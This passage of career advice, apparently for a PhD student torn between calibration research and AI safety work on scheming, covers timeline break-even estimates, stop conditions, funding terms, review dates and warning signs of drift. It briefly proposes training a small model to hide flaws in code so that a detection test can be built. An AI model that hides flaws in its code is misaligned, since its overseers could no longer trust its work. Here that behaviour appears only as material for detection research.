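Next she should plan one core project and decide which year to start it. The start of the third year is sensible because she could have finished a calibration paper by then and would still have time to recover from a failure. If she spends two of her five thesis years on scheming research, worth 0.4 a year, the thesis is worth 1.4 instead of 1, and the break-even T falls from about ten years to eight. If the project also keeps her interested, so that the chance of still wanting to switch rises to 0.8, T falls to about seven.

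The plan should include the conditions under which she would stop. She might begin with a small model that she has trained to hide flaws in code, and give herself four months to build a test that distinguishes it from an honest copy. If the test works only on the kinds of flaw she used to develop it, she should change or drop the approach.

Funding that fixes the topic can undo all of this. 80,000 Hours suggests that applicants seek funding meant for AI safety students and tell potential supervisors about it, since a professor may be more willing to take on a student who brings her own money. But she should read the conditions, because a safety fellowship may take away the protection she wanted, which was being able to return to ordinary calibration if the scheming project fails. The ideal grant pays the student directly and lets her move into or out of safety research.

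She then needs criticism from people who work on scheming before she runs the experiments, because afterward it can change little except the introduction. To make the most of their time, she could follow the advice Casper gave AI Safety Support for learning a subfield, which is to read 40 or 50 papers, take notes on all of them and then produce something, such as a survey or a research proposal. She could send the proposal to two researchers and ask which result would convince them that a model was scheming. If they disagree, she may have found a better project than the one she proposed.

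Last, she should set a regular date to reconsider, such as the end of each academic year, and write down now her estimate of T, her chance of finding a post, and how much she wants to switch. If her estimate of T has fallen below the break-even point, she can bring the core project forward. If it has fallen below the time she has left in the PhD, she should look for safety jobs and think about leaving.

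A fixed date also stops her from changing plans with every new forecast. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and less than three months later all the forecasters in Lifland and colleagues thought one would probably arrive in 2027. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she guessed in January that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March one model had reached about 12, and she thought her guess was much too low. METR's November figure was 27 hours. It is only roughly comparable because METR had changed its tasks, but the January guess looks better than it did in March.

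An earlier review may make sense if something directly affects her plan, such as her advisor leaving, a safety team offering her a job, or another group publishing the test she was building.

### Signs that the hedge has become the career

A student who means to return to scheming will rarely decide on a particular day that she won't. She is more likely to put it off one paper at a time, so it helps to know what that looks like:

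- She writes the paragraph about catastrophic risk after the experiments are finished. If the risk had shaped the work, she could name an experiment that she would otherwise have done differently.
- The core project has missed its starting date twice, both times because of a calibration paper.
- Nobody who works on scheming has criticised her plans in the past year.
- She now thinks calibration matters more for preventing catastrophe than she did when she started, but can't point to a finding that changed her mind.
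- When she has an idea, she thinks of the conference that would accept it before she thinks about what would follow if it worked.
- She used to say that she would switch after her second paper, and now says that she will switch after her first job.
- None of the jobs she is applying for would let her work on scheming.

One of these alone means little, since a deadline or an illness can delay any project. If she recognises three or four, she could ask a friend to read the plan she wrote at the start of the PhD and tell her whether she is still following it.

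She may have changed her mind for good reasons, such as coming to think that the danger is small or discovering that she is much better at calibration than she would ever be at catching deceptive models. In that case she can stay where she is with a clear conscience, but she should stop describing her research as preparation for direct safety work, especially in applications to funders who would fund her because they want that work done.
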